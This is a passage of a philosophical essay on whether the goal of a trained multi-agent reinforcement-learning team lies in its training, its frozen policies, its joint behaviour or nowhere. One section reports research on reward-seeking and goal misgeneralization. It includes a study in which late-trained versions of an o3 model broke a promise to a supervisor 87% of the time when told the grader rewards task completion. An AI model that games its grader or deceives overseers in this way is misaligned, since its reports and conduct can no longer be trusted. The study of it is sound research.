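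A feature's effects explain why it persists in training, as in natural selection. One might still object that training is not really selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which considers applying selected functions to the weights of language models, points out that mutations are random, while training adjusts weights in the direction of lower error. This difference matters less in reinforcement learning, where the learner often tries actions at random before the reward makes some of them more common.

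However, having a function is not enough for having a goal, since the heart has a function but is not an agent. Butlin argues that goals require learning sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system comes to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later. Reinforcement learning normally meets this condition, but training an image classifier on labeled examples does not, because the classifier's answers don't affect which image comes next.

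By this standard, the two-action team has functions but probably no goals. Its game has one state and one step, so each agent faces a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with uncertain rewards. Butlin says systems built for such problems are generally not agents, because their actions do not change the situation they face next. A StarCraft team could qualify, since moving into position now can make a successful attack possible later.

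Butlin also disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about what happens when training stops. Both accounts rely on training, but they locate the goal in different places. For Kenton and colleagues, the trainer is the agent and the frozen policy generally is not. Butlin holds that the frozen system is still an agent with a goal of its own, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning.

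### A duplicate with no history

Suppose a random number generator happens to produce the exact weights of a trained team. The duplicate team would make the same moves in every situation, including those that never arose in training. If goals depend on training history, only the original team has them, even though no one could tell the two teams apart by watching how they behave.

Butlin accepts this consequence. He discusses a network trained on labeled examples to copy a reinforcement learner's actions, and he denies that the copy is an agent even if it behaves identically. The original's learning process responded to how actions led to later rewards, while the copy's only matched outputs to examples. He also holds that "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

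Engineers copy a team's weights whenever they deploy it, but these ordinary copies do not raise this problem because, on an account like Millikan's, functions pass from originals to copies. A handwritten program is a less clear case. If a programmer chose "play 1" after reading the payoff table, she would have written "play 0" for the swapped table. She and her program together therefore pass the retraining test, but they would fail it if she had chosen the number because she liked it.

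A defender of the historical view can reply that training explains why the policies fit the reward so well, while the random duplicate leaves this unexplained. Chance could easily produce a duplicate of the two-action team, since two agents that each pick a fixed action by tossing a coin have a one-in-four chance of both playing 1. But a team that wins complicated battles is so unlikely to arise from random weights that we would rightly look for a process that had selected its weights.

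This reply succeeds as a claim about explanation, but it doesn't help with prediction, because once we know the weights, we learn nothing more about the team's next move from knowing where they came from. We should therefore predict that the duplicate and the original will behave the same way if the task changes after deployment. The duplicate objection is strong against the view that a frozen team's goals depend on its past, but it doesn't count against the claim that the training process was itself goal-directed.

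### What training rewards and what policies pursue

Even a policy with a normal training history may not pursue the reward that shaped it. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the tendencies that led to it, and that these usually have little to do with wanting reward. If a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognize trash, pick it up and carry it. The robot need not acquire a tendency to seek the reward signal. The argument concerns policy gradient methods, the family that includes MAPPO.

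Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that seek it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that care about it above all. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. If the target in training is the only red object, a policy that seeks red objects earns exactly as much reward as one that seeks the target.

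Researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the failure as an agent that remains capable in new conditions but pursues a goal that had only happened to match the training objective. The paper shows that this can happen whenever the training environment is consistent with more than one goal.

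Brown and Young's maze agents illustrate how orderly such unintended goals can be. Nothing in training determined which of two unfamiliar objects an agent should prefer. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a single score, and these scores still predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs they had held back. Shape tended to influence these preferences more than color.

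These findings support part of the training-process view. In the coin example, retraining with the coin elsewhere would presumably produce an agent that goes there, so training was directed at the coin even though the policy was not. But the frozen agent still navigated competently to a place, and treating that place as its target predicts its behavior better than the reward does. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the measure of success that guides learning from the states an agent steers toward, and notes that the two can differ once training ends. If we use the team reward to predict what a deployed team will do, we may be relying on the goal of a training process that has ended.

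Some trained systems respond to what they believe earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 language model from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leadership wanted honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

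| Version of the model | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents changed the model's beliefs about the grader without rewarding either choice, so the late version's policy depended on the results it expected from its actions. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened that dependence. Similarly, *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) found that training with a visible score can make a policy pursue the displayed number in new domains, even when it does worse at its real task as a result.

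This conflicts with Turner less than it first appears to. He was writing about systems that value the reward signal for its own sake, while Højmark and colleagues also count a model that seeks a grader's approval as a means to something else. Turner has since revised part of his argument in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, where he considers reward-valuing systems more likely than he did in 2022. This is partly because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about reward that is already there. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training might also favor related aims, such as having each action reinforced or being deployed.

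None of this can happen in the two-action team, whose policies are too simple to represent a belief about reward. For larger systems, though, researchers have to test whether a policy has the same aim as its training, because the way training works does not guarantee it.

### Adapting while the weights stay frozen

Kenton and colleagues say only that a learned policy "in general" is not an agent, which leaves room for exceptions. Policies with memory are good candidates because they can use what happened earlier in an episode to change what they do later, with no change to their weights.

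Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents played opponents with randomly chosen strategies and weren't told which opponent they faced, so they had to infer its strategy from play. Within a 100-round episode, a trained agent worked out how its opponent behaved and moved to the best response. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, using its tendency to adapt to push it into unfair cooperation.

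Those players had separate interests, but frozen policies can adapt to teammates too. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) built a model that uses a record of recent episodes to coordinate with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked and simulated football. It outperformed methods that updated their parameters for each new partner, and it adjusted when a partner suddenly changed. Its training is awkward for Butlin's account because the model learned from examples to predict the action that a well-matched partner would take, which makes it resemble the copy that he says is not an agent. He could answer that adapting during play is a kind of learning, but then the relevant history may be only a few episodes long, and it takes place after training.

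Agents in the two-action game can adapt in this way if they play repeatedly and see the team reward after each round. For example, both agents could start at 1 and follow the fixed rule "repeat your last action if the team earned 2, otherwise switch". With the original payoffs they keep playing 1. After the swap they earn 1 once, both switch to 0, and earn 2 from then on. Over ten rounds they collect 19, compared with 10 for the original frozen pair. The rule is fragile, because after a single mismatch both agents would switch every round and never match again. Training without payoff swaps would also not favor this rule over "always play 1", which earns just as much.

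Planning could also let an agent respond to changed payoffs without retraining. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that systems that use a model of the environment to search ahead can have a richer form of agency than the minimal kind. If an agent in the two-action game stored the payoff table and searched it for the best pair, editing two numbers in the table would make it play 0 at once. The agent would still need to learn of the change, just as the mouse has to learn that the cheese has moved.

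The complete rule from histories to actions stays the same in a policy with memory, so a defender of the training-process view might object that the policy does not really adapt. The same objection would apply to most training algorithms. Q-learning, for example, changes its stored estimates but never its update rule. Kenton and colleagues themselves treat a simple bandit algorithm as an agent, because what it earns in one round affects how it chooses in the next. Past rewards can also affect the choices of a frozen network that keeps them in memory, and the test does not depend on whether engineers call the changing numbers weights or memory.

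## The case that the goal lies in the joint behavior

People often say that a company is pursuing a new strategy or that a country wants a treaty. They can predict a lot from such statements even if nobody knows which employee or official has the goal. Jørgensen and colleagues base their account of collective agency on such predictions. Their account gives the same verdict on a trained team and a duplicate whose weights were generated at random, because the two behave alike in every situation.

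### What the simpler model has to get right

One correct prediction is weak evidence that a group has a goal. "The pair wants the larger reward" and "each agent always plays 1" both predict that the trained pair in the two-action game will play 1. Their predictions differ only when something changes, so Jørgensen and colleagues require the description of a group as one agent to stay correct under interventions.

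They compare two causal models of the same situation. The detailed model has a separate policy for each team member. The simpler one has a single agent that picks the whole joint action to pursue one goal. Both models separate what happens in an episode from the mechanisms behind it, such as the policies and the payoffs, much as Kenton and colleagues do.

Two translations connect the models. The first, τ, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simpler one. The second, ω, does the same for changes to the mechanisms. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if, for every change y that ω covers,

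P( τ(V) after y ) = P*( V* after ω(y) )

where V stands for the variables of the detailed model, V* for those of the simpler one, and P and P* for the probabilities each model gives. In other words, we can make the change in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the change and read off what the simpler model predicts, and the two answers have to agree. They also have to agree when nobody changes anything. If a model has several stable outcomes, each side is a set of distributions, and the two sets must match.

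The group is a collective agent if the simpler model passes this test and its one decision-maker responds rationally to some utility function. Rationality here usually means best response, which is choosing a policy with the highest expected utility given everything else in the model. Anything responds rationally to a utility function that is the same for every outcome, so Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one whose decision, given the same inputs, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

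### An actor and its critic as one agent

Their first result concerns the one-step actor-critic system that Kenton and colleagues had analyzed, in which neither the actor nor the critic maximizes the reward itself. Kenton and colleagues had also drawn this system as a single agent, without the critic, but did not justify that diagram.

Suppose a reward arrives with probability 0.2 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 does so with probability 0.8. An accurate critic estimates 0.41 for action 0 and 0.76 for action 1, so the actor picks action 1. Swapping the effects of the two actions swaps the estimates, and the actor picks action 0. A single agent that maximized the expected reward would choose the same action as the actor in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this match holds for any reward and transition probabilities,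 so the actor and critic together form an agent whose goal is the reward.

The proof assumes the critic is accurate about both actions. The critic's own utility doesn't guarantee this, because its error depends only on the action the actor takes. If the actor never tries action 1, a critic that wrongly values that action at 0 is never corrected, and the pair can stay with action 0 forever. In practice, the actor has to explore to prevent this.

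The simpler, one-agent model also has no critic, so it cannot cover changes to the critic. Suppose someone freezes the critic's estimates at 0.41 and 0.76 and then swaps the effects of the actions. The actor still picks action 1, which now earns a reward only 41 percent of the time, and the one-agent model is wrong. The collective agent therefore consists of an actor and a critic that is still learning, but a deployed team no longer has the critic.

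The same reasoning should work for a team with an accurate centralized critic. Each actor responds to the critic's estimates exactly as it would respond to the team reward, so we can leave the critic out of the model. But this leaves one agent per actor, all with the same reward, and merging them takes a further step.

### Two agents that share a reward

This further step fails in the two-action game. The detailed model has two stable outcomes, but the one-agent model has only one, in which both actions are 1. Because of this mismatch, the one-agent model is not a valid abstraction, even though the agents have exactly the same preferences.

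The result depends on what counts as rational. Under what Jørgensen and colleagues call first mover rationality, an agent chooses as though its partner will see the choice and give its best response. Agent 1 then expects agent 2 to match its choice, for a reward of 1 if both play 0 and 2 if both play 1. Agent 2 reasons the same way. Both therefore play 1, the second stable outcome disappears, and the pair counts as one best-responding agent.

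This repair can fail when the payoffs are tied. If both matching pairs had a payoff of 2, either action would be rational for a first mover, so the agents could choose different actions and get nothing. A single agent would never choose a mismatch. The agents would need a shared way to break ties, as strangers do with the nine equal levers in Hu and colleagues' game.

The one-agent model also covers only changes to the pair's policies as a whole. If agent 2 breaks and always plays 0, a first mover that still expects its partner to follow keeps playing 1, and the team earns nothing. The one-agent model can't be used to predict this failure because it has no way to represent one member breaking while the other still works. A team could therefore fit the one-agent model and still depend completely on every member working.

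Training can have an effect similar to that of a first mover, although trained agents don't move first. If training restarts with each agent equally likely to choose 0 or 1, it leads to two 1s with the original payoffs and two 0s after the payoff swap, as a single agent would choose. For these two sets of payoffs, the training process and the pair together therefore behave like one agent. They don't if the starting probability is 0.2, because training then leads to two 0s in both cases. A random start isn't always enough either, since separate actors missed the best pair in the Climb Game.

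Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that researchers studying trained teams could replace best response with a learning rule or with local optimality. Their models represent the outcomes where agents can settle, but not the path to them. This limits the models in the two-action game, because the path determines which of the two stable outcomes the team reaches.

### What happens when the policies stop responding

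Their Proposition 16 shows that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. First, its members have independent mechanisms, meaning that nothing else in the model changes their policies. Second, the abstraction is "strong", meaning that every setting of the simpler model's mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed model. Third, the translation of the inputs to the group's decision keeps different inputs distinct.

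The proof compares any two settings of the simpler model's other mechanisms, such as two payoff tables. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting results from some change in the detailed model. The members' policies are the same under both changes, so they act the same way on the same inputs. Since the translation keeps the inputs distinct, the group's decision in the simpler model must also be the same for each input. This holds for any two settings, so the group's decision for a given input never varies between settings, but a non-trivial agent's decision must.

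Jørgensen and colleagues don't apply the proposition to teams after training, but frozen policies fit its description. In the two-action game the agents observe nothing, so inputs don't complicate the case. The frozen pair plays 1 both before and after the payoffs are swapped, and no strong abstraction can turn it into a non-trivial agent. The same is true of each member alone. During training the policies do respond to the payoffs, so the proposition doesn't apply.

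For teams that observe something, the proof also requires the simpler model's inputs to include everything the members can observe, a condition the proposition does not state. Suppose both agents see a light that is red when the original payoffs apply and blue when the swapped ones do, and both have the frozen policy "play 1 on red, play 0 on blue". A simpler model could treat the light's color as part of the payoffs rather than as an input to the decision. The single agent in that model plays two 1s when they give the higher payoff and two 0s when those do. Its decision varies with the payoffs, so it is a non-trivial agent, even though no policy changes.

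If we instead list the light as an input, the conditions hold and the agency disappears, because the pair has a fixed response to each color. Both models predict correctly within their range, but the model with the light has a wider range. It also predicts that if someone shows red while the swapped payoffs apply, the pair will play 1 and earn 1, half of what it could.

Freezing the policies doesn't settle whether a team is a collective agent. A frozen StarCraft team might count as one when it can observe the change, such as a different enemy position, but not when only the reward changes. So the more kinds of change a team can observe and handle, the more plausible it is that the goal lies in its joint behavior.

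### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues tested how closely a one-agent model can approximate a group. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total, but they differ in how much they care about each. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might.

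In the detailed model, every citizen is a player, while in the simpler one each country is a single agent whose utility function has the same form as a citizen's. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how a country's preferences change when its citizens' preferences do, and tested it on 500 more. The baseline in the table always predicts that pollution levels will not change.

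| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports, highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the first rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. The one-agent model is therefore exactly right by construction, and the small remaining error comes from the learning. The model is not guaranteed to be right under median voting, so the low error there is more informative. The poor result for the random citizen needs careful interpretation. The country acts on one ordinary agent's preferences in each draw, but no single prediction can do well when a lottery determines whose preferences count.

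In this simple simulation, the citizens disagreed with each other, but with a suitable voting rule their country still behaved like one agent. The two agents in the two-action game may fail to do so even though they share their only goal. How the group combines its members' choices seems to matter more than whether the members want the same thing.

### Scoring behavior against a goal

We can also measure, without interventions, how well a goal explains what a group actually does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define such a measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, for any decision and any proposed utility function. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we are justified in treating a system as having goals when this helps predict its behavior.

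To turn a goal into predictions, they consider every level of competence. For each expected utility that a policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so as not to assume anything beyond the goal. For a single choice, the probability that such a policy π̂ gives to action a is proportional to e^(βU(a)), where U is the utility and β says how strongly the policy favors better actions. The score for a single choice is then

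max E[ log π̂(a) − log(1/k) ]

where E averages over the system's actual behavior, k is the number of available actions, and the maximum runs over all values of β. If there are several decisions, the terms add up. The score measures how much better the goal predicts the behavior than pure chance does.

In one of their examples, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and can go either way. It scores 0 if it moves randomly, 0.19 nats if it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, and log 2, or about 0.69 nats, if it always does. Log 2 is the maximum for a choice between two actions. Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score, and a system that cannot affect the utility always scores 0.

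MacDermott and colleagues applied the measure to single decision-makers, but we can also compute it for a team. Suppose both agents in the two-action game play 0. Given that agent 2 plays 0, agent 1 earns 1 for playing 0 and would earn nothing for playing 1. Playing 0 is its only best action, so agent 1 scores log 2 and looks perfectly goal-directed. The same is true of agent 2.

Now treat the pair as one agent that chooses among four joint actions, with utilities of 1, 0, 0 and 2. The model gives two 0s the probability

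e^β / ( e^β + 2 + e^(2β) )

which is highest when e^β is √2, and even then only 26.1 percent. Chance would give 25 percent, so the score is log(0.261/0.25), or about 0.04. A competent agent that wanted the team reward would mostly play two 1s, and an incompetent one would choose two 0s little more often than anything else. At two 1s the pair's action is the only best one, and its score is log 4, about 1.39, which equals the sum of its members' scores.

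| Joint action | Team reward | Sum of the members' scores | Score of the pair as one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 0s | 1 | 1.39 | 0.04 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Two 1s | 2 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The row for a mismatch looks odd because the measure gives the maximum score to a policy that reliably does badly, since that is also unlikely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random. With that change, a mismatch scores −0.69 for the pair and −1.39 for its members together, and the other rows stay the same.

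The low score for two 0s does not depend entirely on treating the pair as one decision. If we keep two separate decisions with a common goal, as the definition also allows, the pair scores about 0.3, still far below 1.39. These scores support Jørgensen and colleagues' conclusion that two agents can each respond perfectly to the team reward without the pair acting as one agent that pursues it.

The two accounts disagree, however, about the frozen pair that plays two 1s. The pair gets the highest possible score, but by Proposition 16 it is not a non-trivial agent. The payoff swap shows why, since it lowers the pair's score from 1.39 to 0.04 without changing its policies.

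MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which someone observes the system, and they suggest also applying it under interventions. We can do this for the game by letting the original and swapped payoffs each apply half the time and using the same β for both. A pair that always plays the better match still scores 1.39. The frozen pair scores 0.40, because the best-fitting model, with e^β = 3, gives two 1s a probability of 9/14 under the original payoffs but only 3/14 under the swapped ones. This score seems fairer for a team whose success depends on the payoffs staying as they were.

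The choice of goal matters at least as much. If we allow any utility function over the size of the team reward, a pair that plays two 0s also scores 1.39, because we can suppose it wants to earn exactly 1. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goal can be about the policy's own actions. Their measure is useful only if we have a reason to consider some goals and not others. For a trained team, that reason is usually that we know what reward its designers used.

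Scores also depend on the difficulty of the task. On a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square and 18.9 when it was four squares long, because more policies do well when the goal is larger. Winning an easy battle is therefore weak evidence of a goal. Such scores would be hard to compute for a large StarCraft team, because the method requires running many alternative policies in the environment. Its inventors have tested it only on small problems.

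Their measure does avoid one difficulty with the other accounts, whose verdicts can depend on how we model the same situation. In the mouse example, the procedure from Kenton and colleagues finds an agent if we model the position of the cheese as a mechanism, but not if the mouse simply sees the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues object that these are essentially the same causal model. Proposition 16 has the same problem with the two agents and the colored light, since its verdict on them depends on where in the model we put the light. A score based on behavior doesn't change with these modeling choices.

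### What a group agent needs inside

Some philosophers think that good predictions are not enough to establish agency. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions for agency, based on List's earlier work with Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are, others that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit regard these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient. Companies, courts and universities can meet them.

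List agrees that successful prediction is evidence of agency. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational actors, and if they cannot explain firms' behavior otherwise, we have a provisional reason to believe that firms really are agents. But he holds that being an agent means meeting the three conditions. He also distinguishes group agency from mere joint action. When workers strike or villagers provide a public good together, they coordinate and may share intentions, but the agents are still the individuals.

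During training, a team with a centralized critic comes fairly close to meeting List's conditions. The critic represents what the team can expect from its joint actions, the training objective favors more reward over less, and the actors affect the world. The frozen pair in the two-action game has no state that represents the payoffs or a preference among them. A team with memory and observations does better on the first condition, but it is harder to establish whether it has anything like a preference.

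The team could have a goal even though no single member contains the team's objective. List and Pettit have shown that, for a group to be consistent, its attitude on an issue generally cannot be a simple function, such as the majority view, of its members' attitudes on that issue. In extreme cases a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. The team's goal could likewise depend on how the policies fit together.

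### Asking what "we" should do

The economist Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold think the members' reasoning is what matters. *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) discusses a game called Hi-Lo, which has the same payoffs as the two-action game. Under standard game theory, it doesn't follow that rational players should choose the better match, because each should play 1 if she expects the other to play 1, but should play 0 if she expects the other to play 0. People hardly notice this problem. In an experiment the paper describes, 56 students played two such games. The better match paid ten times as much as the other in one game, and the ratio was only 10 to 9 in the other. In each game, 54 students chose the better option.

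Their explanation is that people can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) spell out the steps. Each player identifies with the group, wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible, and sees that one combination of actions is uniquely best, so she concludes that she should do her part. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In the two-action game, this reasoning leads both players to choose 1.

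The result is the same as for two first movers, but the reasoning differs. A first mover decides what is best for itself and relies on its partner to follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, a first mover would defect, because its partner defects whatever it does. People who reason as a team can instead conclude that both should cooperate. Neither kind of reasoning can choose between two equally good combinations of actions, because both need a single best one.

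In CTDE, the question of what the team should do can arise only during training. Value factorization comes closest to team reasoning, because each agent keeps scores for choosing its part of the best combination of actions. Training with a centralized critic fits less well, because each update adjusts one agent's behavior in response to how its partners currently behave. During execution, the agents have no concept of the group and no common knowledge.

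This seems to favor the training process, since Gold and Sugden think an intention is collective because of the reasoning that produced it. But their view also offers a defense of the deployed team. They describe an intention as a plan that we normally carry out without repeating the reasoning. Someone walking to the station still intends to catch the train even if she is thinking about lunch. A frozen policy might relate to training as her plan relates to the reasoning behind it. The comparison fails if the train is canceled, because she would change her plan and the frozen pair in the two-action game would not.

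The philosopher Michael Bratman draws a related distinction, which Gold and Sugden discuss. When two people sing a duet, each keeps adjusting to the other. If they settle everything in advance and then perform their parts without further interaction, Bratman calls the performance "pre-packaged cooperation", although the planning may have been a shared activity. The two-action pair is a clear case of pre-packaged cooperation. A StarCraft team whose members adapt to each other's movements is more like the duet, at least in its behavior. Bratman also requires that each participant would, in some circumstances, help the other with an unexpected problem. Some trained teams might pass this test and others would not, and we can't tell which from a high training score.

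Other accounts of group action require much less of the members. In *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, Troquard (2025) proposes a formal logic in which a group brings something about when its parts successfully assist each other and every member is involved. Assisting someone means ensuring that the result follows if she tries, and it requires that she is actually trying. For example, when three people lift a piano, each helps the other two, and none could lift it alone. The members need no shared intention, and the group need not be aware of its goal.

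If we are willing to say that both agents in the two-action game try to earn 2, then each assists the other by playing 1, and together they bring about that reward. In this logic, trying is only an outside observer's judgment that someone is exercising control toward a result, so perhaps a frozen policy could qualify. But a pair that plays two 0s could also count as bringing about a reward of 1. We can use the logic to determine who was responsible for a result, as Troquard intends, but not whether the group would have preferred a better one.

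### The functionalist reply

A functionalist would object to the search for beliefs, goals or reasoning as separate parts of a team. On this view, a mental state is whatever plays the right role in connecting a system's inputs to its behavior, regardless of what the system is made of. List relies on the same idea when he argues that agency can exist in biological, electronic or social form. If a team's policies together produce the behavior that a belief and a goal would produce, in a wide enough range of situations, the team has that belief and goal, even though no critic or member represents the goal separately.

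This reply can't support attributing a goal to the frozen two-action pair, whose actions never depend on anything. It does support attributing one to the pair with the colored light, because the state that registers the color plays part of the role of a belief about the payoffs. But that pair can distinguish only two situations, and two fixed rules explain its behavior just as well as a goal does. As a team handles more situations, a list of rules becomes more cumbersome, and describing the team as wanting something becomes more useful.

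Teams whose members cannot share what they know still pose a difficulty for this view. In Dec-Tiger, when each agent listens twice and then follows its own signals, the two open different doors in about a quarter of episodes. A single agent that had heard all four signals would never do that. We can still describe the team as one agent whose two halves cannot communicate. But List notes that a group agent needs to meet certain standards of rationality as a whole to function well, and this team would fail to meet them whenever its halves had heard different things.

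## The case that the goal has no single location

A trained team's goal may have no single location, because some verdicts about the team depend on how a modeler sets up the problem. The pair of agents with the colored light counts as a collective agent if the light is treated as part of the payoffs, but not if it is treated as an input. A thermostat passes the retraining test only together with its designers. The goal's location may depend on how an observer describes the team, or the goal may belong to a larger physical system that does not divide into an agent and its surroundings. Another possibility is that the line between one agent and a team is itself a choice, in which case a single network raises the same question.

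### Choosing a description

Dennett holds that we ascribe goals to systems in order to predict them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarizes his three levels of explanation. We can predict a system from its physical properties (the physical stance), from how its makers designed it to work (the design stance), or by treating it as having beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes the intentional stance as the one we turn to when a system is too complex for the other two. The frozen pair in the two-action game is not that complex, since "each agent plays 1" predicts everything it does. With a StarCraft team, "they are trying to surround the enemy" may be the only useful prediction anyone can make during a battle.

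Abel and colleagues make a more general argument. They start from an existing definition under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each part of this definition depends on a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

We could draw the system's boundary around a whole neural network or only around its last few layers, which would make the earlier layers part of the environment. For a team, we could draw it around one member, all the members, or the members and their training. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether the system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include. We can also invent a goal to fit any behavior. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing that. The pair with the colored light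 adapts if any change in its actions counts as adapting, but not if we view "play 1 on red, play 0 on blue" as one fixed rule.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports. A train's speed also depends on a choice of reference frame, but once we choose one, the speed is a matter of fact. Similarly, once we specify the training process and decide whether it counts as part of the two-action team, whether the team responds to a payoff swap is a matter of fact. Some verdicts also hold in many frames. The frozen pair gives the same output whatever happens, so no standard for what counts as a change in behavior makes it adaptive unless we also widen the boundary.

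### What a goal measure measures

Rajcic and Søgaard criticize attempts to measure goal-directedness, including the score that MacDermott and colleagues proposed. They conclude that such a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not whether the system has a goal.

One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, the pair that plays two 1s might want the largest reward available or any reward of at least 2. Both goals predict the same actions in the original game, so observing the team there can't distinguish them. If someone raised the payoff for two 0s to 3, a pair that wanted the largest reward would switch, while a pair that wanted at least 2 would have no reason to.

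Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that measures designed for one decision-maker fail when agents influence each other. In their example, two mice look for cheese in a grid. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides. The researchers say that if both mice benefit whichever one finds it, neither mouse's utility depends on the other's decision. That seems wrong. If either mouse can find the cheese for both, each mouse's payoff depends on what the other does, as in the two-action game.

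Their broader point has better support. The score of a pair that plays two 0s depends heavily on whether we model the pair as one agent or as two, even though the pair behaves the same either way. But the two scores are answers to different questions, and anyone who asks the same question gets the same score.

Looking inside a system may not show where its goal resides either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment shows that a goal can be hard to read from raw weights, but it is weak evidence for their conclusion, since someone could presumably tell the two groups apart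 by running the networks on suitable examples.

### Why some descriptions are better than others

If goals depend on description, we need a way to choose between descriptions. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. The table shows this approach applied to a pair that has learned to play two 1s.

| Situation | Prediction of "each agent plays 1" | Prediction of "the pair wants the larger reward" | What happens |
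|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs, frozen policies | Two 1s | Two 1s | Two 1s |
| Swapped payoffs, frozen policies | Two 1s | Two 0s | Two 1s |
| Swapped payoffs, training continues | Two 1s | Two 0s | Two 1s |
| Swapped payoffs, training restarts from fair coins | Two 1s | Two 0s | Two 0s |

Training raises the team reward from wherever the policies start, and frozen policies keep what they have learned. This description is right in every row. The two simpler descriptions are each right only in some rows, and this one explains why they work there.

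Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this, because they hold that several interpretations can be valid at once if each predicts well in its own context. The observer still decides which situations matter, but that choice does not change how well each interpretation predicts in them. A developer who will never retrain the team, for example, needs only the first two rows, and the fixed rule is enough for her.

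### Systems that return to a target

It may be a mistake to look for a part of the world that has the goal. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of configurations, its basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. For example, a program can find the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate partway through, the program still arrives at the same answer. Flint also imagines people building a house inside a sealed chamber. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders replace them the next day. The optimizing system is everything in the chamber, including the builders, the materials and the site.

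The two-action team passes this test during training. Suppose training has almost finished, with p = q = 0.99, and someone resets agent 1 to p = 0.1. Agent 1's parameter then rises at a rate of

0.1 × 0.9 × (3 × 0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.18

times the step size. Agent 2 now does better by playing 0, but its parameter falls at a rate of only about 0.007, because its probability of playing 1 is already close to 1. Agent 1 recovers long before agent 2 has moved much, and the pair returns to two 1s. If someone resets both agents to 0.1, they are outside this basin, and training takes them to two 0s.

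Once the policies are frozen, nothing repairs an agent that has been reset. The game also has no state to disturb, so the deployed pair is not part of an optimizing system. Two trained robots that push a box to a mark can be part of one, even with frozen policies. If someone shoves the box sideways and the robots bring it back, then the robots, the box and the floor form an optimizing system. A StarCraft team that wins by following a timed routine might fail this test if someone moved its units at the start.

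Flint argues that we often cannot say which part of such a system does the optimizing. A tree grows toward its full size even after losing branches, but no single part of it does the optimizing. Natural selection may explain how the tree came to exist, but it does not drive this tree's growth. The same reasoning counts against locating a deployed team's goal in its training, because training gave the robots their policies but does not push the box. Flint also discusses whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money, since the person could not earn any without it. He thinks we should stop asking which part optimizes and ask only whether the whole system does.

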